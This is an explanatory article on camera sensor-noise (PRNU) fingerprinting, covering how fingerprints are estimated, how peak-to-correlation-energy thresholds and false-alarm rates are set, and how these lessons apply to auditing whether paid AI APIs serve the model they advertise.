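# Camera sensor-noise fingerprinting as a precedent for verifying which AI model produced an output

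## Source fingerprints and the questions they answer

Source fingerprinting identifies what produced a digital file by a pattern the source leaves in it. Forensic examiners use it to link a photograph to an individual camera. Every image sensor adds a faint, fixed noise pattern to the pictures it records, and in 2005 researchers published the first method for recovering that pattern from ordinary photographs. Similar tests now exist for AI models. People use them to find out which program generated an image, whether a paid service runs the model it advertises, or whether one company built its model from another's.

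The camera test has reached the courts. *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* (Iuliani, Fontani and Piva, 2020) cites as an example *United States v. Nathan Allen Railey*, a 2011 criminal case in the federal court for the Southern District of Alabama. In such cases, the prosecution typically has some photographs and a camera and must show that the camera took them. Jessica Fridrich, an engineer at Binghamton University who works on the method, told Barker (*Research links digital images, cameras*, 2006) that defendants in child-pornography cases would often reply that the pictures came from somebody else's camera.

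In the AI case, customers reach a model through an API (application programming interface), a network service that takes text from their program and returns the model's reply. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, queried three unofficial resellers of well-known commercial models. At two of them, the endpoint (the network address for one named model) sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 gave answers that a fingerprinting tool matched to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical licensing questions through Google's own API but about 37% through the resellers, even though the fingerprinting tool identified the model at all three resellers as Gemini-2.5-flash. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy alone cannot show why the resellers' scores were lower.

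### How a sensor leaves a pattern

A camera sensor is a grid of millions of light-sensitive cells, roughly one per pixel. Each cell contains a photodiode, which generates a current proportional to the number of photons that strike it (Martin, Maxion and Newman, *Forensic Camera Identification*, 2024). The camera's electronics turn that current into a number, the pixel's brightness.

No factory makes the cells exactly alike. Farid (2015) explains in *Photo Forensics* that they vary slightly in size and material, so some convert light a little more efficiently than others. Fridrich gave the news outlet Innovation Trail the example of a cell that consistently registers 2 percent more than its neighbour because it is 2 percent larger. If the camera photographs a perfectly even sky and the neighbour records a brightness of 200, the larger cell records 204, and it will do so again in the next picture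 of that sky. In a dim scene where the neighbour records 50, the larger cell records 51.

Examiners call these small fixed differences photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. PRNU remains when many pictures are averaged, whereas other noise, such as that from stray electrons, changes at random from one picture to the next and largely averages out. According to *Sensor Fingerprints* (Kirchner, 2022), PRNU also survives ordinary compression and filtering, though a completely black or fully saturated image carries none of it. Kirchner is cautious about uniqueness, writing that manufacturing imperfections "are believed to" make every sensor physically unique and that a pattern spread over so many pixels is very unlikely to recur by chance.

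### How a language model produces text, and what an API hides

A language model's counterpart to a camera's sensor is its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. Software converts the incoming text into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

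Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature $T$ the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Two possible tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at $T = 1$ have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$. At $T = 0$, the software always takes the most probable token. The same weights can therefore produce quite different text at different temperatures, and a customer who notices a change may be unable to tell whether the provider altered the temperature or the model.

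Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities just described (−0.22 for 0.8, −1.61 for 0.2), would help, and some APIs return them with the text. The same weights should give the same values. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran one model on different chips and software versions and found small differences, which they consider minor compared with those a change of model would cause. But providers decide how many log-probabilities to return, if any. Of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, two returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, three for the top five, two for a single token, and four returned none.

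A customer who gets only text sees the sampled tokens but not their probabilities. An auditor needs to send the same prompt about a hundred times to tell whether a token's probability is 0.8 or 0.7. A text-only API also hides any instructions the provider adds before the customer's prompt, how each request is routed, and whether the provider has quantized the model (stored its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory). One kind of text classifier distinguishes different models with about 98% accuracy, but when Cai and colleagues trained it to separate four models from their quantized copies, its accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.65%, about the same as chance.

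### Two errors and a threshold

Source tests for both cameras and models usually compare a score with a threshold. The examiner computes how well the questioned item agrees with a reference, or how badly it disagrees, and flags the case if the score passes the threshold. The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation, which the examiner keeps unless the score is too extreme for it. A false alarm is a flag raised when the null hypothesis is true, and a missed detection is a failure to flag the case when the null hypothesis is false.

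A flag has opposite meanings in the two fields, and the victim of a false alarm changes with it.

| | Camera test | API audit |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Some other camera took the image | The endpoint serves the advertised model |
| A flag means | Match | Mismatch |
| A false alarm harms | The owner of an innocent camera | An honest provider |
| A missed detection helps | The person who took the image | A provider that cheats its customers |

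Martin and Newman (2024) associate false positives with wrongful convictions in *Significance of image brightness levels for PRNU camera identification*. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly treat the false-positive rate as the main safety measure in *KBF*, a method for auditing resold APIs, because a false accusation seriously harms an honest provider.

The choice of null hypothesis also determines who bears the burden of proof. Martin and Newman recount the criticism that forensic glass analysts begin by assuming that a fragment from the scene and a fragment from the suspect share an origin, which leaves the defendant to show otherwise. Camera examiners avoid this problem by assuming at the start that the image came from "some unknown camera". API auditors begin by assuming that the API serves the model it claims to serve. This assumption favors the provider, so the burden stays with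 the accuser, but it also means that a pass shows fairly little. An auditor who sends too few prompts will pass almost every provider, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating a failure to find a difference as proof of honest service.

Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but lets more guilty cases through. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a trade-off curve called the receiver operating characteristic. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect test. Iuliani and colleagues cite an area of 0.99 for older cameras with a good reference. However, the area includes false-alarm rates that no court would tolerate. The relevant part of the curve for a criminal case is the far left end, where false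 alarms are very rare.

In the standard camera test, examiners compute a score called peak-to-correlation energy, which measures how sharply the noise in an image lines up with the camera's fingerprint. They declare a match when the score exceeds 60. In the large study behind that threshold, the test falsely matched 0.0024% of non-matching pairs, or about one in 42,000, and found 97.62% of true matches.

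Nothing comparable exists yet for APIs. Zhang and colleagues tested two methods on six endpoints they built, three serving the claimed model and three substituting another. LLMmap, the fingerprinting tool from their main audit, had a false-alarm rate of 3% and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing, which compares two sets of answers statistically, had a false-alarm rate of 4.67% and missed 18.67% of substitutions. The lower false-alarm rate is 1,250 times the camera figure. It also comes from three endpoints that the researchers ran themselves, whereas the camera study covered more than a million images from several thousand devices.

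Part of the gap is deliberate. *API-TAIL* (2026), another proposal for text-only auditing, accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 10% for each honest endpoint, and Fang and colleagues set their test at 5%. Such rates may be good enough for a customer deciding which supplier to question, but they are a weak basis for publicly accusing any one supplier. In a field study, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. If all 28 had been honest, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged 1.4 on average. So most of the seven are probably real mismatches, provided the 5% rate holds for resellers whose settings outsiders can't inspect, but this calculation can't identify which of the seven are false alarms, if any.

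### Four different questions

Police, prosecutors and defence lawyers ask whether a particular camera took a particular image in cases that range from child abuse and terrorism to extortion and bullying. Their access is often good. An examiner who has the suspect's camera can take as many reference pictures as the test requires. *Camera recognition with deep learning* notes that investigators without the camera can compare the image with a database of patterns from earlier cases. Searching a database multiplies the chances of error. At a false-match rate of 0.0024%, a search through 100,000 unrelated fingerprints would return 2.4 false matches on average. Such error rates are of particular interest to American federal judges. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) explains that, under the *Daubert* standard for scientific evidence, these judges consider whether a method is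 testable, whether it has a known error rate, what standards govern it, whether it has passed peer review and how widely experts accept it.

Courts and investigators who have a generated picture or text want to know which generator made it. They may have a list of candidate generators, but they usually did not choose the prompt and may not know it. Developers can deliberately add a signal, called a watermark, to identify their outputs, but *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* reports unstable error rates and no controlling standard for watermark detection. A tool that picks the nearest candidate can also mislead, because the true source may be missing from the list. In the resale audit, for example, LLMmap placed the GPT-5 endpoints nearest to GLM-4-9B, at distances of 20.88 and 23.50, while the official GPT-5 was only 13.14 from its own entry. The nearest match was therefore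 not especially close, and Zhang and colleagues say that such a match supports an identification without proving it. The case that these endpoints were not serving GPT-5 is stronger than the case that they were serving GLM.

Whether an endpoint serves model M matters first to buyers. It also matters to researchers, because Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that had relied on resellers of this kind. The auditor can send any prompt and can usually compare the output with the official API's, or run the model locally if its weights are public. The question may also matter to regulators. *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a news report from Taiwan's 商傳媒, suggests that the US Federal Trade Commission's rules on deception could cover undisclosed substitution. The report distinguishes substitution from degradation, where the provider serves a lower-precision copy, and from drift, where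 the weights change under the same name. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) adds the case of a provider that swaps the model on only some requests.

Researchers do not agree on what should count as the same model. Cai and colleagues treat a quantized copy as a substitute. Fang and colleagues allow for reasonable differences in temperature, added instructions and serving software before they call an endpoint different. The definition has to be settled before the audit begins, since a provider can fail under one and pass under the other.

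Model owners ask whether another model derives from M's weights, as in the dispute over the language models Solar and GLM. A derived model is made by changing existing weights, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on new data), merging two models or pruning parts away. An owner has M's weights and can compare them directly with the other model's if those are published. Otherwise the owner has only the text that the other model's API returns. The owner's question can have a different answer from the buyer's question, which is whether an endpoint serves M as advertised. If a reseller fine-tunes M and sells the result under M's name, the endpoint does not serve M as advertised, but its model still derives from M.

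### One unit, many copies

Two iPhones of the same model have different sensor patterns, so a camera fingerprint identifies one physical device. Every copy of an AI model's weights carries the same fingerprint, whether it is in the developer's data centre, on a reseller's server or on a thief's laptop. Martin and colleagues distinguish between identifying "*this* camera" and "this *kind* of camera", and even a perfect match to an AI model does only the second. It can point to the weights, but an investigator needs other evidence, such as access logs or payment records, to learn who ran them and on which machine.

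The difference also affects how well anyone can measure errors. The study behind the camera threshold used about 6,900 cameras, each with its own fingerprint, which provided a huge number of non-matching pairs. Fang and colleagues tested 16 endpoints. Although copies of the weights are identical, the text a customer receives also depends on the temperature, the hidden instructions and the serving software, which is why Fang and colleagues describe their method as fingerprinting the served endpoint, not the weights alone.

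## Extracting a camera's fingerprint and matching an image to it

To test whether a camera took a photograph, an examiner first estimates the camera's fingerprint from pictures known to come from it. The examiner then extracts the noise from the questioned photograph and measures how closely it agrees with the fingerprint. Most of the procedure is nearly twenty years old, and researchers still follow it. *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (2026) uses essentially the same formulas. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) also use them in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, which tests the procedure on 30 recent phones.

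### The sensor model

The procedure rests on a simple model of a picture:

$$I = I_0 + I_0K + \Theta$$

Here $I$ is the picture the camera records and $I_0$ is the picture a flawless sensor would have recorded. $K$ is the PRNU fingerprint, a grid with one number for each pixel, and $\Theta$ is all other noise. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. If a pixel registers 2 percent too much light, its value in $K$ is 0.02.

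Most cells deviate by much less. In *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, Fridrich puts the average squared value of $I_0K$ at 0.5 for an evenly grey picture with a brightness of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The typical deviation is therefore about 0.7 brightness levels, or roughly half a percent, though the figure varies strongly from one camera model to another.

Fridrich also gives a fuller model with a separate term for dark current, the electrons that heat releases in a cell even when no light reaches it. Dark current grows with temperature, exposure time and the camera's sensitivity setting (ISO). For most purposes she includes it in $\Theta$. An estimator built around one manufacturer's processing would be more accurate in principle, but the simplified model suits almost every make of camera.

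### Isolating the noise

In any ordinary photograph the scene is vastly stronger than the fingerprint, so the examiner removes as much of the scene as possible. A denoising filter $F$ smooths away fine grain and keeps the larger shapes. Subtracting the smoothed picture from the original leaves the noise residual:

$$W = I - F(I)$$

The filter leaves traces of sharp edges in the residual, along with some detail from grass, brickwork and hair, which look like grain. Most researchers still use a wavelet filter, which separates a picture into coarse and fine detail, then smooths selectively. Martin and colleagues say the method's inventors chose it because it gave the best experimental results, probably by suppressing edges well. Kirchner says other filters have since brought moderate improvements.

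Even with a perfect filter, one residual would give a poor estimate of the fingerprint. If the remaining noise in each pixel is typically 3 brightness levels, it is about four times as strong as the fingerprint, which contributes about 0.7 levels at a brightness of 128.

### Averaging the residuals

The examiner therefore combines the residuals of many pictures:

$$\hat K = \frac{\sum_l W_l I_l}{\sum_l I_l^2}$$

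The hat marks an estimate, and $l$ indexes the reference pictures. Dividing a picture's residual by its brightness, $W_l/I_l$, gives a rough estimate of $K$. The formula averages these estimates, weighting each by the picture's squared brightness.

The weights matter because the fingerprint is stronger in bright pictures. In a bright picture (brightness 200), the cell whose true $K$ is 0.02 should add 4, but random noise adds another 1, so the residual is 5 and the rough estimate is 5/200, or 0.025. In a dim picture (brightness 50), the cell should add 1, but random noise subtracts 1, so the residual and the rough estimate are both zero. A plain average of the two estimates is 0.0125. The weighted formula gives $(5 \times 200 + 0 \times 50)/(200^2 + 50^2)$, or about 0.0235, which is much closer to 0.02.

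If the noise is random, independent from picture to picture and follows a bell curve, this is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of $K$ that makes the observed residuals most probable. Its variance is $\sigma^2 / \sum_l I_l^2$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise. If the pictures are equally bright, the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. In the example with noise of 3 levels and brightness of 128, the typical error in $K$ is 2.3 percentage points with one picture and 0.43 with 30, slightly less than the typical deviation the examiner is trying to measure. The estimate for each pixel is still rough, but the test combines millions of them.

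Traces of the scene cancel in much the same way. A window frame that leaves a bright trace on one set of pixels in the first picture falls on different pixels in the second, while the sensor's cells stay in place. The cancellation fails if the reference pictures all show the same view, because the window frame then lands on the same pixels every time. A questioned photograph of that view could then match the traces of the scene as well as the sensor. Martin and colleagues guarded against this by ensuring that no picture used for a fingerprint showed the same scene as a questioned picture.

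The ideal reference picture is bright, featureless and not overexposed, and Fridrich recommends out-of-focus shots of a cloudy sky. She reports that as few as 20 ordinary photographs can give a good fingerprint, depending on the camera, and that about half as many sky pictures are enough. The examiner doesn't need the camera itself, as long as the reference pictures provably came from it. Video requires far more images, often thousands of frames, because it is so heavily compressed.

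A colour picture yields three fingerprints, one each for red, green and blue. Fridrich adds them using the standard weights for converting colour to grey, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Loison and colleagues use only green, because sensors have more green cells than red or blue ones, so the camera has to estimate fewer of the green values.

### Cleaning the fingerprint

Averaging preserves PRNU along with anything else that recurs in the same place in every picture. Each cell of a typical sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, and the camera fills in the two missing colours by interpolating from neighbouring cells, which leaves a faint repeating pattern. The circuits that read out the sensor row by row or column by column can leave stripes, and JPEG compression, which handles a picture in small square blocks, can leave a grid. Cameras of the same model share many of these patterns, which makes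 their fingerprints look alike.

Examiners remove the stripes and much of the interpolation pattern with a step called zero-meaning. In the common Bayer layout, every two-by-two block of cells has one red filter, one blue and two green. The examiner splits the fingerprint into four smaller grids, one for each position in the block, then subtracts each row's average from every value in that row and does the same for the columns. If three neighbouring values in a row are 0.013, 0.007 and 0.010, and the row's average is 0.010, they become 0.003, −0.003 and zero. This removes whatever the whole row had in common but leaves the PRNU almost intact, because its positive and negative deviations nearly cancel over a row of a thousand or more cells.

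The examiner removes other regular patterns in a second step, Wiener filtering in the frequency domain. A Fourier transform rewrites the fingerprint as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A random pattern such as PRNU spreads its strength fairly evenly over all of them, but a repeating grid concentrates its strength in a few. The Wiener filter estimates how much of each wave's strength exceeds random noise, and the examiner subtracts that amount. For example, if a wave has a strength of 10 and the estimate is 8, the examiner scales the wave down to 2. An inverse transform then turns the waves back into pixels.

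Fridrich calls the discarded material the linear pattern and notes that examiners can use it to identify a camera's model or brand. Martin and colleagues clean the questioned picture's residual as well as the camera's fingerprint. Kirchner describes the benefit of further cleaning steps as often marginal. The standard steps are too weak for heavily compressed video, so examiners add a filter that removes the compression spikes.

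### Correlation

The fingerprint's strength in the questioned picture rises and falls with the brightness of the scene. The examiner therefore multiplies the camera's fingerprint by the picture, pixel by pixel, and compares the product $I\hat K$ with the picture's residual $W$. The basic measure of agreement is normalized correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (X_i - \bar X)(Y_i - \bar Y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (X_i - \bar X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (Y_i - \bar Y)^2}}$$

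Here $X$ is the residual, $Y$ is $I\hat K$, $i$ runs over the pixels, and the bars denote averages. The result is 1 for patterns that rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 for exact opposites, and close to zero for unrelated patterns.

When two patterns are unrelated, each pixel is as likely to raise the sum as to lower it, and the standard deviation of the correlation is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ pixels. For one million pixels, that is 0.001. If a questioned picture of this size has a correlation of 0.01 with a camera's fingerprint, the correlation is ten standard deviations from zero. Unrelated random patterns would practically never produce a correlation that large, even though the fingerprint accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the variation in the residual.

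The first researchers to use PRNU relied on correlation alone. In 1999 Kurosawa had shown that hot or stuck pixels could identify a video camera, but his method required some dark frames. Jan Lukáš, Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan needed none in their founding experiment, published in 2006, which used about 320 images from nine consumer cameras. They averaged the residuals to obtain each camera's reference pattern, then searched for that pattern in individual pictures as one would search for a hidden watermark. They estimated the rates of false alarms and missed matches, including after JPEG compression and brightness adjustment. The experiment could show that the method worked, but nine cameras make only 36 pairs, too few to show much about how often two fingerprints resemble each other by accident. By 2008 the same group had published the weighted estimator, zero-meaning and a replacement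 for plain correlation.

### Peak-to-correlation energy

The replacement is peak-to-correlation energy, or PCE. The examiner slides the fingerprint across the residual, one pixel at a time in both directions, and computes the correlation at every shift. Only the correct shift pairs each pixel with the cell that recorded it. If the camera took the picture, the correlation has a sharp peak there and looks like random noise everywhere else. PCE compares the two:

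$$\mathrm{PCE} = \frac{\rho(s_{\text{peak}})^2}{\dfrac{1}{N-|A|}\displaystyle\sum_{s \notin A}\rho(s)^2}$$

The numerator is the squared correlation at the peak, and the denominator is the average squared correlation over all shifts $s$ outside $A$, a small square around the peak that is commonly 11 by 11 pixels. Many programs give PCE a minus sign when the correlation at the peak is negative, so that an inverted pattern can't count as a match.

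In the example of a million pixels, the correlations at the wrong shifts have a typical size of 0.001. A correlation of 0.01 therefore gives a PCE of $0.01^2/0.001^2$, or about 100, which is above the usual threshold of 60. A correlation of 0.007 would give only 49.

One reason for the change was that the same correlation can be stronger evidence of a match in one comparison than in another. A correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from the mean for a one-megapixel picture but only five for a picture a quarter of that size. With plain correlation, examiners had to set a new threshold for each fingerprint. PCE measures the noise level separately for each comparison, so one threshold can serve for all fingerprints, as Martin and colleagues note.

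PCE also gives some protection against the regular patterns that cleaning misses. Binghamton University's published code for the method, *Camera Fingerprint*, describes hidden periodic patterns as a source of false identification that lowers PCE. A grid that repeats every eight pixels lines up with itself at shifts of 8, 16, 24 and so on, so it raises the correlation at all of those shifts and increases PCE's denominator along with the peak. If the grid raises the peak to 0.01 but also raises the typical correlation elsewhere to 0.005, the PCE is only 4.

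This check misses a shared pattern that doesn't repeat across the picture, because such a pattern lines up only at the correct shift. Loison and colleagues found a component shared by all phones of the same model. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, plain PCE detected between 11.2% and 52.5% of true matches, depending on the phone and its software.

### Cropped and resized pictures

The comparison works only if the picture's pixels line up with the sensor's cells. An error of a pixel or two makes the peak disappear. If someone has cropped the picture, the examiner can find the right position by sliding the fingerprint over it. If someone has also shrunk it, the examiner has to try many possible scales, enlarging the picture by each one and sliding the fingerprint again. Fridrich's search tries ratios of $1/(1 + 0.005k)$ for $k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, or about 200 ratios between full size and half size.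 The examiner can't narrow down the scale gradually, because the score is just noise until the scale is almost exactly right.

Fridrich tested this on 720 photographs that one four-megapixel Canon G2 took over four years. She cropped each by a random amount of up to half in each dimension, shrank it to between 50% and 100% of its size and compressed it as a JPEG. The search missed only two of the 720, both highly textured, and for the rest it recovered the cropping and scaling to within two pixels. None of 915 pictures from other cameras matched. The result is strong, but it comes from a single camera with an excellent fingerprint made from 30 uncompressed pictures of blue sky.

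Each additional scale and position that examiners test is another chance for unrelated noise to produce a high score, so they need a higher threshold when they search more widely. When they know nobody cropped the picture, Kirchner recommends testing only the original alignment. They may still have to repeat the test with the picture upside down, because people don't always hold a camera the same way up.

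### Why true matches fail

Darkness and saturation weaken PRNU even when they affect only part of a picture. Texture weakens the match by leaving more of the scene in the residual. Fridrich used measures of brightness, flatness and texture to predict the correlation for small blocks of a picture. She developed this method to detect forgeries, but it could also help an examiner judge whether a low score is surprising, which it may not be for a dark picture of dense foliage.

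Martin and colleagues tested how exposure affects matching, using 28 smartphones of ten models. Their app photographed each scene at the automatic setting, then with half the exposure time and half the sensitivity, and then with twice the exposure time and three times the sensitivity. They made the fingerprints from normally exposed pictures and used the threshold of 60. They matched all of the normally exposed pictures to their phones, 85.7% of the underexposed ones and 82.9% of the overexposed.

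These averages combine very different results. On the four Google Pixel 2 phones, the test recognized 0.14% of the underexposed pictures and 0.07% of the overexposed ones. On the other 24 phones, it recognized practically all of the underexposed pictures and about 97% of the overexposed ones. A general loss of signal in poor light can't explain that difference, and neither can saturation, because none of the overexposed pictures had pixels that met the software's definition of saturated. Martin and colleagues suspect that Google's proprietary image processing is the cause, but they did not test this. An examiner should therefore be cautious about applying one average miss rate to every phone.

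Digital zoom crops the picture and enlarges what is left, so it shifts and stretches the fingerprint. The search over positions and scales can often undo this. Other processing inside the camera is harder to reverse. Many cameras with zoom lenses straighten the curved lines that the lens produces, and the amount of straightening depends on the zoom setting, so a fingerprint made at one setting may not line up with a picture taken at another. Video stabilization moves each frame by a different amount. High dynamic range (HDR) photography merges several exposures, and the camera may shift parts of the picture differently to follow moving objects. Kirchner reports that researchers have realigned such pictures region by region, but only on a handful of smartphones.

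Compression and resizing also permanently remove information. Strong JPEG compression can erase the fingerprint from smooth areas, where it would otherwise be easiest to detect. Halving a picture's width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels. In the earlier example, this would double the typical chance correlation to 0.002, so a correlation of 0.01 would give a PCE of 25 instead of 100. Social networks often compress and shrink the pictures users post, which is why Kirchner considers low resolution and strong compression a growing practical problem.

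A poor reference fingerprint lowers every score for that camera. PCE depends on the square of the correlation, so a fingerprint noisy enough to halve the correlation cuts the PCE to a quarter. Better reference pictures help, but making them resemble the questioned picture may increase false matches. When Martin and colleagues tested underexposed pictures against fingerprints also built from underexposed pictures, the test detected 99.99% of true matches but falsely matched 15.74% of pictures from other cameras.

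## Setting the threshold and measuring false alarms for cameras

Iuliani and colleagues say researchers accept the usual PCE threshold of 60 because experiments found a negligible false-alarm rate. A theory also predicts how often unrelated noise will reach any given PCE, so an examiner can derive a threshold from a tolerable false-alarm rate. But in the largest test of the method, false alarms at 60 were about five billion times as common as the theory predicts.

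### From a tolerable error rate to a threshold

The theory relies on a procedure devised by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The examiner first fixes the highest tolerable false-alarm rate, $\alpha$. The examiner then uses the test that detects the most true matches among those that stay within $\alpha$.

This order suits cameras because the false-alarm rate is much easier to calculate than the detection rate. If another camera took the picture, the score is random and follows a known distribution. If the suspect's camera took it, the score depends on how strongly the fingerprint shows in that picture, which varies with the camera, the exposure and the scene. Pérez-González, González-Iglesias and colleagues (2015) therefore note in *Fast sequential forensic camera identification* that an examiner can set the threshold from the false-alarm rate but can't calculate the resulting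 detection rate. Under the usual assumptions about noise, a simple threshold on the score still detects at least as many true matches as any other test with the same false-alarm rate, however strongly the fingerprint shows.

The examiner needs data from the camera itself to predict the detection rate. Pérez-González and colleagues leave out each reference picture in turn, build a fingerprint from the others and score the omitted picture against that fingerprint. This shows how high true matches tend to score for that camera.

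The false-alarm calculation needs no such data. Suppose another camera took the picture. Dividing the correlation by its typical chance size gives a standardized score, $z$. PCE is the square of $z$, so the PCE of 100 in the earlier one-megapixel example corresponds to a $z$ of 10. If the noise is random, $z$ follows the standard bell curve, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that such a quantity exceeds $x$. The false-alarm rate at a PCE threshold of $\tau$ is then $Q(\sqrt{\tau})$, and the threshold for a chosen rate is

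$$\tau = \left[Q^{-1}(\alpha)\right]^2$$

where $Q^{-1}$ reverses $Q$. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, $z$ must exceed 1.645, so the PCE threshold is only 2.7. For a rate of one in a million, $z$ must exceed 4.75 and the threshold is 22.6. At the usual threshold of 60, $z$ must exceed 7.75. The theory puts the chance of that at about $5 \times 10^{-15}$, or one in 200 trillion.

This calculation counts only positive correlations. If the software squares the correlation, which removes its sign, strongly negative correlations also pass the threshold and the predicted false-alarm rate doubles. Martin and colleagues use the signed score. They note that this could change the distribution behind the threshold of 60, but think it is unlikely to affect the error rates.

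### The cost of searching

The formula assumes that the examiner tests a single alignment of the picture and the fingerprint. A wider search needs a higher threshold, and a small extension of the formula shows how much higher. Suppose there are $k$ alignments, and each has a probability $p$ of exceeding the threshold by chance. If the alignments are independent, the probability that none of them does is $(1-p)^k$. The false-alarm rate for the whole search is therefore

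$$\alpha = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

To keep that rate at $\alpha$, the examiner needs $p = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/k}$ at each alignment. Putting this value into the earlier formula gives

$$\tau = \left[Q^{-1}\left(1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/k}\right)\right]^2$$

A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels cropped from a photograph of 2,000 by 2,000 could have come from any of 1,001 × 1,001 positions, or about a million. If the examiner also tries 200 scales with a million positions each, there are 200 million alignments to test.

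| Search | Alignments ($k$) | Threshold for $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ | Predicted false-alarm rate at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position only | 1 | 22.6 | $4.7 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| Upright and upside down | 2 | 23.9 | $9.5 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| A million positions | 1 million | 49.5 | $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| A million positions at each of 200 scales | 200 million | 59.9 | $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |

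The threshold rises slowly with the number of alignments searched because the tail of a bell curve falls so fast. Searching 200 million alignments instead of one requires a threshold less than three times as high. The higher threshold still rejects some true matches. For example, a picture with a PCE of 40 at the correct alignment passes if the examiner tests only that alignment but fails if the examiner has to search for it.

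Other forensic examiners face the same problem, often without noticing it. Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024), in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, considered an examiner checking whether a tool cut a particular wire. The examiner makes a test cut with the blade, then slides the wire along the test cut to find where the scratches agree best. For a wire 2 millimetres thick and a two-sided blade 15 millimetres long, they count at least 15 separate comparisons. A computer that shifts the image of the wire one pixel at a time makes about 40,000.

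No error-rate studies of cut wires were available, so Vanderplas and colleagues borrowed a rate of 2% per comparison from three studies of other scratched surfaces. At that rate, 15 independent comparisons have a 26% chance of producing at least one false match. The camera test can search far more alignments only because its predicted error rate at each one is so small.

Neighbouring positions on a wire share most of the same scratches, so 40,000 overstates the number of independent chances. Neighbouring alignments of a photograph may also be related. This can't raise the chance of at least one false peak much above the formula's value, because that chance is never more than $k$ times the chance at a single alignment, and the formula gives almost exactly that maximum when the rates are this small. Vanderplas and colleagues recommend that examiners report the size of the surfaces they compared,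 so that others can work out the error rate for the whole examination. A camera examiner could similarly report the positions, scales and orientations searched.

### The Flickr test

A prediction of one false alarm in 200 trillion depends on the assumption that the noise is random. Testing that assumption requires many cameras, and few laboratories could buy thousands of them. In *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Filler (2009) used photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They collected 1,053,580 photographs from 150 camera models and sorted them into 6,896 sets, each from one user and one camera. They made each fingerprint from 50 photographs and used 6,827 fingerprints in their comparisons.

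The test for false alarms between different models consisted of 1,024,050 comparisons between fingerprints and photographs from cameras of other models, an average of 150 for each fingerprint. The highest PCE was 57.3, so the threshold of 60 produced no false alarms.

They then made the same number of comparisons between fingerprints and photographs from other cameras of the same model. This time about 0.046% of the scores, or roughly 470, exceeded 60. When they compared photographs with the fingerprint of the camera that was supposed to have taken them, 2.38% scored below the threshold.

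Goljan and colleagues also simulated an investigator searching a database of known cameras for the source of a photograph. They compared each of 145 photographs with all 6,827 fingerprints, making nearly 990,000 comparisons.

The often-quoted false-alarm rate of $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$ combines the results for different models and for the same model. It is an estimate for a photograph and a camera picked at random from the Flickr collection, which have a probability of about 0.0523 of being the same model:

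$$0.0523 \times (4.6 \times 10^{-4}) + 0.9477 \times 0 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-5}$$

Almost all of the false-alarm rate comes from same-model comparisons. Their weight of 0.0523 reflects how popular certain cameras were among Flickr users. If all 150 models had been equally common, the weight would have been about 0.0067 and the overall rate about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, even though the test's ability to distinguish any two cameras would have been the same.

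An examiner therefore shouldn't quote the overall rate in every case. If the metadata shows that a particular camera model took the questioned photograph, and the suspect owns one, then the other cameras that could have taken it are also of that model. The relevant false-alarm rate is then the same-model rate of $4.6 \times 10^{-4}$, about one in 2,200. Quoting the overall rate of about one in 42,000 would make the test look 19 times more reliable than it is for that suspect. Even the same-model rate is an average over many models and may be too low for some.

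### Why the prediction failed

The comparisons between different models give the clearest evidence that the theory itself is wrong. If it were correct, about one score in a million would exceed 22.6, so the highest of the 1,024,050 scores should have been near 23. The highest was 57.3, and under the theory the chance of any score reaching that level was about two in a hundred million. The test produced no false alarms at a threshold of 60, but the highest score was much closer to that threshold than the theory predicts.

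The theory assumes that $z$ follows the same bell curve for every photograph, but real photographs vary in texture, brightness and compression. PCE adjusts for the overall noise in each comparison by measuring the correlation at the wrong shifts. Chance correlations can still be larger at the correct shift, because the photograph's strong and weak areas line up in both patterns only there.

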